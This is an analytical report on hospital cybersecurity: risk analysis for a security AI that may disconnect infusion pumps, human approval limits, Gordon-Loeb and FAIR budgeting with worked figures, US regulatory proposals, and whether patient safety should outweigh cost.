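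3. **Estimate the risk.** The hospital expects 50 wrong disconnections a year. A new order is waiting in one case in ten, and in one in twenty of those nobody notices in time. That gives 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25 serious injuries a year, or one every four years.
4. **Compare it with a limit chosen beforehand.** If the hospital accepts no more than one such injury in 100 years, the risk is 25 times too high.
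5. **Reduce the risk, starting with the design.** If the AI blocks only the unknown address, orders still arrive. Suppose this cuts the number of wrong disconnections to two a year. The estimate falls to 0.01 injuries a year, which just meets the limit. Alarms and other protective measures come next, and warnings in the manual come last because they depend on people reading them.
6. **Look for new risks.** The narrower block leaves a route through the pump server, so the team has to repeat the analysis for an intruder who uses it.
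7. **Keep counting after installation.** If the hospital sees ten wrong disconnections in the first year instead of two, the estimate was wrong and the analysis starts again.

ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers. Applying it, the maker of the pump would consider what happens if the pump loses its network connection for any reason. IEC 80001-1 extends risk management to the hospital, which connects devices that their makers tested separately. Under this standard, the hospital should manage safety, effectiveness and security together when it installs, changes or removes something on the network. IEC 81001-5-1 covers the security work of companies that develop health software, including threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), security testing and handling newly discovered weaknesses.

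A security product that isn't made specifically for health care may not count as health software, and if it doesn't, IEC 81001-5-1 doesn't cover it. The pump's manufacturer may not know about the product either. The hospital's own analysis under IEC 80001-1 may therefore be the only one that considers the pump and the security AI together, and a small hospital may have nobody to do it.

Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for more of this work. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is guidance on what to submit before selling a device in the United States. According to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance to Address New Federal Requirements*, availability is one of the guidance's five security objectives, and manufacturers' effort should grow with the risk. For example, a thermometer in a safety-critical control system needs much more analysis than a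 simple, unconnected one.

None of the three standards defines an acceptable level of risk, so the hospital has to set the limit. The method also works less well for attacks than for accidents, because engineers can measure how often a worn valve fails, but an attacker looks for the sequence of events that analysts rated as unlikely. Security teams therefore often rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of how often that will happen.

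### When attacks move faster than staff

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every disconnection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written with CISA and other agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The companies that contributed to the guidance included Darktrace, which sells automated responses to attacks and so has a commercial interest in automation.

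But an attack can also escalate before anyone notices. Suppose an attack does h units of harm a minute and a person takes t minutes to answer. If the attack is real, waiting adds h × t. If the alarm is false, waiting avoids the harm of a needless disconnection, D. Waiting is therefore better only if:

p × h × t < (1 − p) × D

With h = 4 and D = 5, the AI can wait up to five minutes for a person to decide if an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, and up to 75 seconds if the chance is 50%. If the pump is safe offline and D is 0.5, the five-minute limit falls to 30 seconds, and few hospitals can get an answer that fast at night. The formula assumes the person always decides correctly, so the real limits are shorter.

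Human approval also loses its value when people are asked for it too often. Spending one minute on each of the 1,010 daily alarms would take one person almost 17 hours. A person with that workload will soon start pressing "approve" without reading, so nobody will actually be checking the AI's decisions.

It makes sense for the AI's authority to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The AI can act immediately when the action is small and easy to reverse, such as blocking one outside address. A person should approve anything that could interrupt treatment or affect a whole ward. For cases in between, the AI could cut off the device or account for 15 minutes while it calls someone.

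The hospital must then decide what happens if nobody answers. An office computer can stay disconnected until morning, but a pump waiting for new orders should probably go back to a restricted connection to its server, even though an intruder might benefit. The hospital should also limit how many devices the AI can disconnect in an hour without a person's approval, since a bad update like CrowdStrike's would otherwise affect every ward before anyone had read the first alert.

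### What nurses and patients know

In *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine*, a perspective article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Carboni, Brightwell and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians and patients can contribute to security. Designers of these systems often treat users as the weakest link instead. The article uses two earlier studies, one of Swedish hospitals and one of a British smart home.

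In the Swedish study, Hedström and colleagues compared the written security rules at two small county hospitals with what staff did. They interviewed 24 clinicians and three security managers. Staff stuck passwords above their computers, and one was written on the wall of a consultation room. Everyone shared one open login to the patient registration system. Yet staff were careful with information they considered sensitive. A counsellor sometimes left very private details out of a patient's record because many other people could read it.

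Carboni and colleagues take this as evidence that staff make informed judgements about security and don't simply lack training. That seems partly right. The counsellor's judgement about the patient's privacy was better than the written rule, although a doctor who later needed the missing details might disagree. A password on the wall is harder to defend because any visitor can read it, and a shared login makes it impossible to tell who opened a record.

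Security AI could also mistake the open login for a stolen account, because it is active all day and many people use it. If the AI suspended it, reception would stop for the whole clinic. The designers could have learned of this risk by asking a receptionist.

The British system, SPHERE, used sensors to detect changes in the health of older people at home. The sensors recorded data such as temperature, noise, movement between rooms and water use. Researchers held focus groups with 13 older adults who had taken part in a year-long pilot. Most liked the system, but one worried that hackers could use the data to find vulnerable people who lived alone. Others had received advertisements for funeral plans, apparently because of their age, and feared that the sensors would attract more unwanted attention.

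Deciding whether to cut off a home monitor is harder because there may be no nurse nearby. The patient may have information the AI lacks, for example that a grandson installed a new router yesterday. The AI could ask the patient before cutting off the monitor, and phone a carer if nobody replies. If it does cut off the monitor, the patient needs to know at once that nobody is watching the readings.

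Carboni and colleagues recommend studying how people already protect information at work, treating users as contributors, and designing security with them from the start. They compare this to patient safety, where many specialists now value people's ability to adapt to changing conditions as well as their adherence to protocols. However, they know of no example of designing security with users in digital medicine, and they acknowledge that tight budgets and staff shortages may make it difficult. They base their argument on two small studies, neither of which measured whether involving users prevents attacks.

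Related research gives the argument some support. *Leveraging human factors in cybersecurity* (Pollini, Callari and colleagues, 2021) examined health-care organisations and found that a better security culture did not always mean closer compliance with the rules. It also found that conflicting rules can create weaknesses. A nurse who must never share a login but must record every dose immediately may have to break one of those rules on a busy night.

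For the pump, the hospital could ask nurses to help write the protected list and decide which alerts should prompt a phone call. It could also give them a button that means "do not disconnect, patient at risk". Thieves might misuse the button, so it should work only at the bedside, and its effect should expire after about an hour.

### Whose traffic goes first?

Network-management AI raises the same question of how much harm each choice would do and whether someone can reverse it in time.

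Suppose an overloaded wireless link carries 20 megabits a second. A monitor alarm of 1,000 bytes takes 0.4 milliseconds to send, so letting it go first barely delays the other traffic. A 200-megabyte brain scan takes 80 seconds if it has the whole link and more than five minutes if it has a quarter of it. Five minutes is fine for a routine check-up but may be too long for a stroke patient, and the scan may be competing with a video call in which a distant specialist is examining someone else.

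The AI should therefore rank traffic by how much harm each minute of delay would do. The type of message is a poor guide to this, since a routine scan and an urgent one look identical on the network. The doctor who orders the scan knows whether it is urgent and could mark it that way. If every doctor marks every scan as urgent, the label no longer helps the AI rank them, so someone has to review how often each department uses it.

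Monitor alarms need the equivalent of a protected list, a small share of the link that the AI can't give to other traffic. Other traffic needs a guaranteed minimum too, because under strict priority a steady stream of urgent messages could hold up an ordinary blood result all night. The hospital can test both by deliberately overloading the link and measuring the slowest alarms on each ward, since the average delay wouldn't reveal the one alarm in a thousand that arrived a minute late.

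A wrong priority is harder to spot than a disconnected pump, because no device goes offline and nobody gets an alert. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends setting thresholds at which an AI-run system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. For example, if any monitor alarm takes more than two seconds to arrive, the network could switch from the AI's priorities to fixed ones that engineers and nurses agreed on beforehand. The fixed priorities will use the link less efficiently, but staff will know what they are.

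## How much security does a hospital buy when cost decides?

Testing a detector before it acts, reserving network capacity for alarms and keeping someone on call at night all cost money that a hospital could spend on nurses. Economists usually work out how much to spend on security with a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider an organisation deciding how much extra to spend on protecting some of its information. They use these quantities:

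- λ is the money the organisation loses if a breach happens.
- t is the probability that someone attempts one. The potential loss is L = t × λ.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the organisation spends nothing extra.
- z is the extra spending, and S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after it.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is v × L. Spending z reduces it to S(z, v) × L, so the net benefit is:

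[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Under the model's assumptions, each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. The organisation should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

The model's best-known result is that this point comes surprisingly early. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S. In one, S = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. For a given v, this is the same as S = v × e^(−kz), with k = −α ln v, so each extra million removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The net benefit is then:

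vL × (1 − e^(−kz)) − z

It is highest when k × vL × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(k × vL) / k. Dividing by the expected loss vL and writing x for k × vL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is:

ln(x) / x

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e. The same upper limit applies to the other family, S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where β is at least 1. When β is 1, the limit is 25%.

The 37% figure is a maximum, though people sometimes mistakenly quote it as a target for a security budget. The best amount is often much lower. The figure also covers only spending on top of the protection an organisation already has.

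Another result of the model matters for old medical devices. In the first family, making very vulnerable information even slightly safer is so expensive that the best extra spending is zero. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, for example, spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A hospital could treat this as a reason to stop patching an old infusion pump and put it behind a firewall or replace it, but could also use it as an excuse to leave the pump as it is. In the other family, the best spending keeps rising with vulnerability, and a hospital cannot easily tell which family describes its own network.

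### One hospital with two possible budgets

Suppose a hospital expects an attack this year, so t = 1. The attack has a 30% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $20 million, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = $6 million. Spending an extra z million dollars on security lowers the chance of success to S = 0.3 / (z + 1). The hospital minimizes the sum of its expected loss and extra spending when z = √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million, which is 24% of the original expected loss. This spending lowers the chance of a breach to about 12%.

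Suppose a breach would also cause $60 million of external harm, to patients and to the other hospitals that have to take them in. (The next section discusses whether anyone should put a price on harm to patients.) If the hospital counted this harm, L would be 80, the best spending would be √24 − 1, or about $3.9 million, and the chance of a breach would fall to 6%.

| In millions of dollars | Hospital counts its own loss | Hospital counts all harm |
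|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | 1.45 | 3.90 |
| Hospital's expected loss | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Expected external harm | 7.35 | 3.67 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 11.25 | 8.80 |

The larger budget saves everyone combined about $2.45 million, but it leaves the hospital $1.22 million worse off. A finance director who counts only the hospital's own costs would therefore choose the smaller budget. At that budget, spending another dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm, but only one dollar of that harm would fall on the hospital.

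Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the model to external harm in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They showed that counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external harm, for the same kinds of function. In the example, the expected external harm before any extra spending is 0.3 × $60 million = $18 million, so the increase can be at most about $6.6 million. The actual increase is $2.45 million.

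A government could close the gap by requiring a minimum level of security, making the hospital pay for the external harm, or sharing the cost through a subsidy. In this example, the subsidy would have to cover 75% of the extra spending, which is also the external share of the harm (60 out of 80). A fixed payment with no conditions would not change the hospital's calculation, because each extra dollar of security would still cost it a dollar.

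Current penalties are far too small to make hospitals spend much more on security. *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items as Health Care Data Breaches/Settlements Continue*, an alert from the law firm Saul Ewing, describes a settlement that the US health department announced in September 2026. Ambry Genetics, a genetic-testing company, agreed to pay $700,000 over a 2020 breach that may have exposed the information of 225,370 people. The settlement came more than six years after the breach and amounts to about $3 a person. Adding $700,000 to the hospital's $20 million loss would raise its optimal security spending by only about $43,000.

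### Unknown probabilities and extreme losses

The model needs numbers that hospitals don't have. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or of its success, and that large losses are also hard to estimate. In the example, if v could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the hospital's best spending ranges from $0.4 million to $2.2 million. A hospital can justify almost any budget within that range by choosing a suitable v.

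The 37% ceiling also depends on the shape of S. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on using the model, notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to a large range of functions, but it doesn't hold for every function. Security often can't be bought in small increments. If the hospital's only option were a $5 million system that stopped every attack, the system would be worth buying because the expected loss is $6 million, even though the hospital would be spending 83% of that loss.

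Extreme losses are a deeper problem because the model assumes risk neutrality, which means that a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. Gordon and Loeb say this assumption becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which they exclude. An organisation that wants to avoid disaster should spend more than the model's optimum.

But the threat of bankruptcy can also reduce security spending. If the hospital has only $10 million to lose, it may ignore any loss beyond that, since its creditors and patients would bear the rest. L is then 10, the best amount to spend falls to $0.73 million and the chance of a breach rises to 17%. A nearly bankrupt hospital can therefore have the weakest financial reason to protect its patients, even if its managers care about them.

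### FAIR

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a common method for estimating the model's inputs. The security executive Jack Jones developed it, and the Open Group, a standards organisation, publishes it. It divides risk into how often a loss happens and how much it costs, then keeps dividing these until someone can estimate each part.

Suppose attackers seriously try to break into a hospital four times a year, and 5% of attempts succeed. That gives 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 breaches a year. If each costs $12 million, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year. The hospital would lose nothing in about four years out of five, which is one reason security budgets are easy to cut.

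Analysts enter ranges, such as two to ten attempts and $2 million to $40 million per breach. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and shows how likely the hospital is to lose more than any given amount. Unlike a single figure, this reflects the uncertainty in the estimates and shows the board how much the hospital could lose in a bad year. The results are still only as good as the ranges. If the experts have never seen a month-long shutdown, they may leave it out of their estimates, and the simulations will then omit it as well.

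FAIR separates primary losses, such as lost work and repairs, from secondary losses, which arise when other people react, for example by suing or going elsewhere. A delayed cancer diagnosis enters the calculation if the patient sues, but it may cost the hospital nothing if the patient never finds out why the diagnosis was late. A hospital could correct for this by repeating the analysis from the patients' point of view and showing its board both results.

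### What hospitals spend and what breaches cost

Few hospitals set their budgets this way. They usually start from last year's figure or a share of the IT budget. Surveys by HIMSS, a health-technology association, have put security at roughly 6% or 7% of the IT budget. At that rate, a hospital that spends $500 million a year, 4% of it on IT, would spend about $1.3 million on security.

That is close to the $1.45 million in the worked example, but it is the hospital's whole security budget, while the $1.45 million is what the hospital should add to its existing protection. A hospital can't work out from security's share of the IT budget whether spending another $100,000 would prevent more than $100,000 of losses. The share can also be misleading, because it falls when a hospital buys an expensive new patient-record system, which makes the hospital appear to neglect security.

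The loss figure boards see most often comes from IBM's annual report on data breaches. Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, reports that health care had the highest average breach cost of any industry for the 13th year. According to Saul Ewing, the 2026 report studied 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average across all industries was almost $5 million worldwide and $11.5 million in the United States.

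IBM's average covers the organisation's own costs, such as investigating the breach, notifying people and losing business. It leaves out harm to patients, including the extra inpatient deaths that Neprash and colleagues found, and costs to neighbouring hospitals. It also covers only organisations that had a breach, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is.

An average also understates the worst cases. Scripps Health put its loss from the 2021 ransomware attack at $112.7 million, about 17 times IBM's average. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, affected 190 million people and cost its owner, UnitedHealth, nearly $2.9 billion, according to Digital Health Insights. If the hospital in the worked example used IBM's average of $6.64 million as its L, its best extra spending would be about $0.4 million, roughly a tenth of what it would spend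 if it counted all the harm from a $20 million breach and its effects on others.

### Why small hospitals may buy nothing

The model assumes an organisation can buy a little security for a little money. Gordon and Loeb note that if fixed costs are high enough, the best choice is to invest nothing. This is a serious problem for rural hospitals.

Suppose a small rural hospital would lose $5 million in a successful attack, and everything else is as in the worked example. Its optimal extra spending on security is about $225,000, for a net benefit of only about $50,000. If it must first pay more than $50,000 for a licence, a consultant or part of a specialist's salary, the investment loses money. The hospital's chance of a breach then stays at 30%, while the larger hospital's falls to 12%.

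A rural hospital may lose little money from a security failure because it is a small business, but the harm to patients may be large because the nearest alternative is usually much further away.

Rural hospitals also have little spare money. In *Congress Members Move to Offset Coming Cuts to Rural Hospital Funding*, Carey (2026) describes bills meant to protect them from cuts in the budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and asks whether these bills will be enough.

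Ten such hospitals could share one fixed cost. With a net benefit of $50,000 each, they could together spend up to $500,000 a year on a joint security team before the arrangement lost money. A shared team would also solve the staffing problem from the previous section, since one small hospital can hardly have someone on duty every night to decide whether to reconnect a pump. However, an attacker who broke into the team's systems might reach all ten hospitals.

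A bill in Congress deals with the shortage of trained people. A Senate committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Enhancement Act* (2026) in January, and WBIW's *Houchin introduces bipartisan Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Enhancement Act* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House version in July.

### AI helps attackers and defenders

AI makes some attacks cheaper, for example by letting a criminal send a different convincing email to every nurse in the country. According to Saul Ewing's summary of IBM's 2026 report, more than one in four organisations had experienced an AI-driven attack, 56% more than a year earlier. These attacks added almost $1 million to the average cost of a breach. The added cost may not all be due to AI, because criminals who use AI may also be better organised or choose richer targets. IBM also sells security products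 and services.

AI also finds software flaws faster, which can help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, but a defender benefits only after someone writes a patch and the hospital installs it. Hospitals are often slow to install patches, partly because the manufacturer of a device such as a pump may have to approve any change to it. The US health department, HHS, cites a survey in which 60% of organisations with a recent breach said the breach could have happened because they hadn't installed an available patch.

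Defence is getting cheaper too. The Tsetlin machine that Jaiswal and colleagues tested runs on a computer the size of a bank card, and AI can sort alerts that would otherwise take an analyst all day. An invented example of the model, with S = v / (αz + 1), shows how these changes might combine if AI doubles v, α or both.

| | v | α | Best extra spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
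| Without AI | 0.3 | 1 | $1.45 million | 12% |
| AI helps only attackers | 0.6 | 1 | $2.46 million | 17% |
| AI helps only defenders | 0.3 | 2 | $1.23 million | 9% |
| AI helps both equally | 0.6 | 2 | $1.95 million | 12% |

If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the hospital pays about a third more and is no safer. If AI helps only defenders, the hospital uses part of the gain to cut its security spending, so its patients don't get the full benefit. Hospitals will probably also differ. A large one with its own analysts may be in the last row of the table, while a small one with nobody to run the new tools may be in the second.

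The table leaves out the harm that security AI itself can cause. A cheap detector that wrongly disconnects pumps adds to patients' risk, and its price doesn't reflect that risk.

### The HIPAA Security Rule proposal

Governments can also require a minimum level of security. The US Security Rule, part of the HIPAA health privacy rules, already covers electronic health information, but it leaves a lot to each organisation's judgement. HHS explains that organisations must encrypt this information only when doing so is "reasonable and appropriate". An organisation that decides encryption isn't must write down why and use an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable.

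In January 2025 HHS proposed to replace much of this discretion with fixed duties. Its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) sets out the duties, and *Your IT Security Budget May Need to Increase*, from the law firm Manatt, summarizes them.

| Subject | Proposed duty |
|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypt electronic health information, with limited exceptions |
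| Logins | Ask for a second proof of identity as well as a password |
| Network | List all equipment and software, map where patient data goes, and divide the network into separate zones |
| Testing | Scan for weaknesses every six months, and have qualified people attack the systems at least once a year |
| Backups | Keep copies no more than 48 hours older than the live data, and test every month that they work |
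| Audit | Check compliance with the rule every year |

The list of software would include AI that handles patient data or learns from it. A hospital's risk analysis would also have to cover which data the AI reads and who receives its output. HHS expects that health organisations will probably need to invest in AI to defend against attackers who use it.

BenefitsPRO (2025) reported the government's estimate that the rule would cost about $9 billion in its first year and about $6 billion a year for the next four. The government calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. It didn't try to predict how many breaches the rule would prevent.

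That sounds achievable, but it depends on the cost estimate. If the real cost were twice as high, the rule would have to prevent 14% to 32%. But the calculation counts only people whose information is exposed, not a patient whose blood test arrives late because of ransomware, so the rule could be worth its cost to patients even if it failed to break even. Both errors are hard to measure, so the break-even figure is best treated as a rough check that the proposal isn't absurd.

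### Industry objections and the delay

The proposal received more than 4,700 comments. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from a trade group for companies that make patient-record software, summarises the main objections:

- The government had assumed that the yearly audit would take two hours. The association calculated that complying with the rule would take a single software company more than 12,700 hours, about a year's work for six people.
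- The same duties would apply to large hospital groups and to practices with no security staff.
- Organisations would have only 180 days after the rule took effect to meet most of the new duties. The association wants at least 18 months for the most complex ones, such as adding a second proof of identity to every system.
- Many people supported encryption and separate network zones in principle but wanted more exceptions.

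The association's members would have to do much of this work, so they have a reason to estimate high. But two hours is plainly too low for a serious audit of a hospital. Smaller providers also complained. Digital Health Insights quotes a therapist, Elizabeth Didie, who argued that if even the largest companies struggle to prevent breaches, it makes little sense to put the burden on the smallest.

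Didie has a point about fixed costs. But attackers target small organisations too, and some of the duties, such as keeping a recent backup, are cheap compared with losing every patient's record. It would be better to give small providers more time to comply and help them pay.

HHS defended the 180-day deadline by arguing that most of the proposal only spells out what the existing rule already expects. This is hard to accept, because HHS itself estimates the first-year cost at $9 billion, and the cost would not be that high if organisations were already doing most of this work. Perhaps they should have been doing it, which is a good argument for the duties but not for the deadline.

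Some of the proposed requirements are also vague. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association objects that passwords would have to follow the recommendations of a "current authoritative source", which the rule doesn't name. Engineers can't test a system against an unnamed standard. The association suggests using guidelines that HHS already publishes with the health industry, though it admits that the main ones date from 2023.

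*Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that HHS might finish the rule soon, despite concerns that it could cost billions. The department had been aiming for that month but has since moved the rule to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. Paula Stannard, the official in charge, has acknowledged the concerns about cost but also stressed how much attacks cost the industry. The EHR Association welcomes the chance to improve the rule but accepts that the delay also has a downside, because the attacks haven't stopped.

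### Money from Congress

On 17 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden reintroduced the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, first proposed in 2024. The bill would move from voluntary cybersecurity standards to tighter enforcement and provide $1.3 billion to help hospitals comply, according to *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance* (Muoio, 2026).

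*Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity* (Gatz, 2026) describes a bill that would set aside $800 million for rural hospitals and those serving underserved urban communities. HHS would have to set and update minimum standards. Health organisations would need yearly security tests and independent audits, as well as a plan for restoring care after an attack or a major technology failure. They would face higher penalties for not complying.

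If $1.3 billion were shared equally among roughly 6,000 US hospitals, each would get about $217,000. That is small compared with the extra $2.45 million in the worked example, and it wouldn't persuade a large hospital to do much more than it already planned. But it could cover the fixed cost that makes security a bad investment for a small hospital. It therefore makes sense to direct most of the money to rural and poorer hospitals.

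*Senators introduce cybersecurity bill with standards for hospitals*, Becker's Hospital Review's report on the 2024 version of the bill, noted that the American Hospital Association had opposed minimum standards for hospitals. That version would also have removed the limits on HIPAA fines for cyberattacks and exposed executives to jail if they failed to sign off on the requirements each year.

A different bill, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act, has got further. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent around the start of October (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare*). The bill would have HHS require all private health-care organisations to adopt minimum security measures, such as a second proof of identity at login, so one of the delayed rule's main requirements could become law through this bill instead.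 It would also give rural organisations guidance on preparing for attacks.

Guidance costs little to publish, but a hospital needs someone with the time to follow it. One-off grants have a similar weakness, because a rural hospital could use the money to buy security AI this year and then, as its other funding falls, have nobody to read the alerts.

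## Should patient safety come before economic value?

A hospital with nobody to read its security alerts is probably short of nurses too, so telling it to put patients before money doesn't settle what it should buy. People who say that patient safety should come before economic value may have any of three rules in mind:

- Absolute priority: the hospital takes every measure that makes patients safer, whatever it costs.
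- Strong priority: the hospital takes a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.
- Full counting: the hospital counts harm to patients as carefully as its own losses, but a high enough cost can outweigh that harm.

Even full counting asks more of a hospital than the usual budget calculation, which leaves out most of the harm to patients.

British employers have worked under strong priority for decades. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a safety measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure even if the costs exceed the benefits, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the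 reduction in risk.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's view, turns this into a formula. A measure is not worth doing if:

costs / benefits > DF

DF is the "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for setting it, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb from the nuclear industry. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

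### Replacing pumps that nobody can patch

Suppose a hospital owns 200 infusion pumps with a security flaw that the manufacturer will never fix. Replacing them would cost $6,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. An attack through the old pumps would cost the hospital $5 million and kill ten patients, each of whom would otherwise have lived ten more healthy years. The hospital estimates a 6% chance of such an attack over the next ten years and assumes that new pumps would prevent it. These figures are invented.

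A healthy year, which economists call a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), is one year of full health for one person, or two years at half of full health. The hospital values each one at $100,000. Replacing the pumps would save the hospital an expected 0.06 × $5 million = $0.3 million and save patients an expected 0.06 × 100 = 6 healthy years, worth $0.6 million.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision | Replace if the chance of attack is above |
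|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own money only | Saves $0.3 million, costs $1.2 million | Keep | 24% |
| Full counting | Total benefit $0.9 million, costs $1.2 million | Keep | 8% |
| Strong priority, factor of 2 | Net cost of $0.9 million is 1.5 times the benefit to patients | Replace | 4.8% |
| Strong priority, factor of 10 | The same | Replace | 1.1% |
| Absolute priority | None needed | Replace | 0% |

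The strong-priority rows subtract the hospital's own savings from the price before comparing it with the benefit to patients, as HSE's guidance recommends.

Suppose the hospital can also put the old pumps behind a firewall for $100,000, which cuts the chance of an attack from 6% to 1.2%. The firewall saves the hospital an expected $240,000 of its own money, so it is worth buying even without counting the benefit to patients. With the firewall in place, new pumps would prevent the loss of only 1.2 more healthy years, at a net cost of $1.14 million, or 9.5 times the benefit to patients. Full counting and a factor of 2 would then both allow the hospital to keep the old pumps, while a factor of 10 would narrowly require it to replace them.

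Absolute priority would still require the hospital to buy new pumps, at $950,000 per healthy year, and to replace them whenever a slightly safer model came out, even if that left no money for nurses. New pumps also carry risks, since a nurse is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar model. A rule that always puts safety first can't help a hospital choose between two risks to safety. HSE's staff guide says nobody can remove a risk entirely without stopping the activity, and a hospital can't stop giving people drugs. Absolute priority is therefore not a serious option, and the disagreement is between strong priority and full counting.

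### The argument for priority

The case for giving patients' safety extra weight goes roughly like this:

1. Patients can't consent to the risk or avoid it.
2. The hospital owes its patients a special duty.
3. The people who save the money are not the people who come to harm.
4. Therefore, the hospital should give harm to patients more weight than an equal financial gain.

The claim about consent is mostly true. A patient who arrives unconscious can't ask about the pumps, and one who picks the hospital for a planned operation could ask but probably doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Publishing a list of unpatched devices would inform patients, but it would also inform attackers.

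But people who can't consent don't necessarily want more security. Almost any patient would choose an old pump over no pump, and many accept much larger risks from surgery. If the hospital could ask all its future patients whether to spend $1.2 million on pumps or on night nurses, they might not choose the pumps. Because these patients can't consent, the hospital has to decide for them, and it should try to make the choice they would make if they knew the facts.

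A hospital also has a special duty to its patients because it accepts them into its care when they are ill and often helpless, and it chooses the machines it connects to them. A shop that loses its customers' addresses never took on a comparable responsibility. However, the hospital owes the same duty to a patient connected to a pump and a patient down the corridor who needs a nurse. The duty rules out leaving patients at risk to raise profits, but it doesn't determine which patients to protect when the hospital can't protect them all.

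A hospital's special duty to patients in its care also does not cover patients at the hospital next door, who wait longer when an attack diverts ambulances there. If that duty were the only reason to give safety extra weight, these patients' safety would get less weight, although they have even less control over the first hospital's security than its own patients do.

*Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (Flechais and Chalhoub, 2023) summarises earlier work on a familiar problem in the ethics of risk, that people who decide about a risk may neither suffer from it nor pay for it. For example, a finance director who saves money by keeping the old pumps is very unlikely to be a patient attached to one during an attack.

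In a hospital owned by shareholders, the mismatch between who gets the savings and who bears the risk is almost complete. In a public or charitable hospital, the $1.2 million may pay for other patients' care, so patients as a group get both the savings and the risk, though the ten who die get no share of the savings. But the mismatch shows only that the finance director's calculation leaves something out. Counting all the harms and benefits would correct that without giving safety any extra weight.

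The case for giving patient safety extra weight therefore depends on consent and the special duty. Both arguments are most convincing when the money would otherwise be spent on something that does not benefit patients.

### What else the money could buy

The most serious objection to strong priority is that the money hospitals spend on security could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose the hospital could instead spend $0.9 million, the net cost of the new pumps, on a programme to spot sepsis early, which gains one healthy year for every $30,000.

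| Option | Net cost to the hospital | Healthy years gained | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall around the old pumps | Saves $0.14 million | 4.8 | None |
| New pumps without a firewall | $0.90 million | 6 | $150,000 |
| New pumps after the firewall | $1.14 million | 1.2 | $950,000 |
| Sepsis programme | $0.90 million | 30 | $30,000 |

If the hospital buys the pumps instead of the sepsis programme, it gains 6 healthy years and gives up 30. At ten healthy years per life, it gives up three lives to save less than one. Those three patients are easy to overlook because they will never know that a security budget contributed to their deaths.

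The table compares health with health, so readers can see that 30 is more than 6 without deciding what a healthy year is worth in dollars. Flechais and Chalhoub list a "fallacy of pricing", the mistaken belief that people must give a risk a monetary value before they can weigh it.

Researchers have estimated what health systems give up when they spend money on something new. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) found that about £13,000 of extra spending in England's National Health Service produced one healthy year. For the United States, Vanness, Lomas and Ahn (2021) estimated that each extra $104,000 of health spending leads to the loss of one healthy year, because it raises insurance premiums and some people lose their coverage. These are national averages, and a particular hospital may have much better or worse uses for its money. But they suggest that $950,000 per healthy year is poor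 value almost anywhere.

The objection also applies to laws. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission argues that overly strict rules on medical devices may lead manufacturers, especially small ones, to stop supplying a device or to launch it later, which may harm patients. About 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. The EU has already extended the deadlines for meeting its current device rules several times because of possible shortages. Manufacturers have an interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, since patients can't benefit from a very secure pump if their hospital can't get it.

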